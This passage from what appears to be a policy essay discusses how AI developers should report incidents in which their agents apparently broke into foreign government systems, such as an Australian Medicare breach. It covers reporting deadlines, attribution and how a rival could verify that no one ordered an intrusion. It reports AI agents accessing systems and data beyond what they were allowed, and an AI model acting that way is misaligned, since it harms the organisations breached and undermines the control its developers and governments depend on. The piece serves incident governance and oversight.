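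It could even discourage companies from looking for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it reviewed about 50 petabytes of records, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. It then faced a task force, a parliamentary inquiry and a possible referral to the police. A company that kept fewer records and never reviewed them would have had nothing to report. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had searched for similar cases in Australia and found none, but outsiders can't easily tell whether there were none or the search was shallow. A law that punished late reports more heavily than the accidents themselves would reduce this problem, though victims might reasonably object.

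Australia was considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents by the end of the year, as part of AI legislation planned for 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic said they would welcome it. Dave Orr, who leads Anthropic's safeguards work, told the inquiry that the company would already notify the authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner".

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, would probably not have covered this case. It gives large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office. That term mostly means death, injury or a heightened risk of catastrophe, and an agent that reads a foreign government's file names has caused none of these. The report also goes to a California office, so it would not help an investigator in Canberra identify an intruder.

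For attribution, the victim needs the report early, even if it is incomplete. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had waited because it wanted more facts, and that it had since learned "it is better to inform even with partial information". A short message that an OpenAI agent may have entered a system gives the victim a reason to save its logs and to hold off accusing anyone else. Newsbeast's *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI χάκαραν 55 κυβερνητικές ιστοσελίδες*, relaying the Financial Times, cites a warning from a co-founder of the forensics company Asymmetric Security that the delay between the incidents and OpenAI's notices could hamper a full investigation.

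Once OpenAI tells the US government about an agent that is still attacking foreign networks, the government knows about the attack and, under the disputed duty described above, would have to act. Governments that reject this duty may therefore be wary of demanding such reports.

### A report that a rival can believe

Australia believed OpenAI at once, but OpenAI was admitting fault and came from an allied country. If the US government gave China the same explanation for an intrusion, Chinese officials would have more reason to suspect that "rogue AI" was an alibi.

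Parts of such an explanation are easy to check. A developer can tell the victim the name of a test file its agent created and the minute it did so, and the victim can look for the file on its own server. OpenAI and Hugging Face matched their evidence in much the same way in July. But this confirms only whose agent it was. To show that nobody ordered the break-in, the developer would have to disclose the agent's task and recorded reasoning, and a rival could suspect that these had been edited. An American company might also refuse to show Beijing records that reveal how its models work and where its defenses failed. Outside reviewers both governments trusted could read the records instead, if the two could agree on any.

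Routinely reporting minor incidents would also help. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organizations about incidents, most of them presumably minor. If Beijing regularly received such notices about minor accidents it had not detected, it would have a sense of how often they happen and some reason to believe a notice about a serious one. It would not have that reason if a government reported accidents only after being caught.

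The agents' other activity may be the most persuasive evidence that a US intelligence service was not behind the Medicare breach. In the weeks around the breach, agents linked to OpenAI also flooded the US Department of Education with requests about school counselors. A US intelligence service that wanted Australia's health statistics would have had no reason to do that to its own government.
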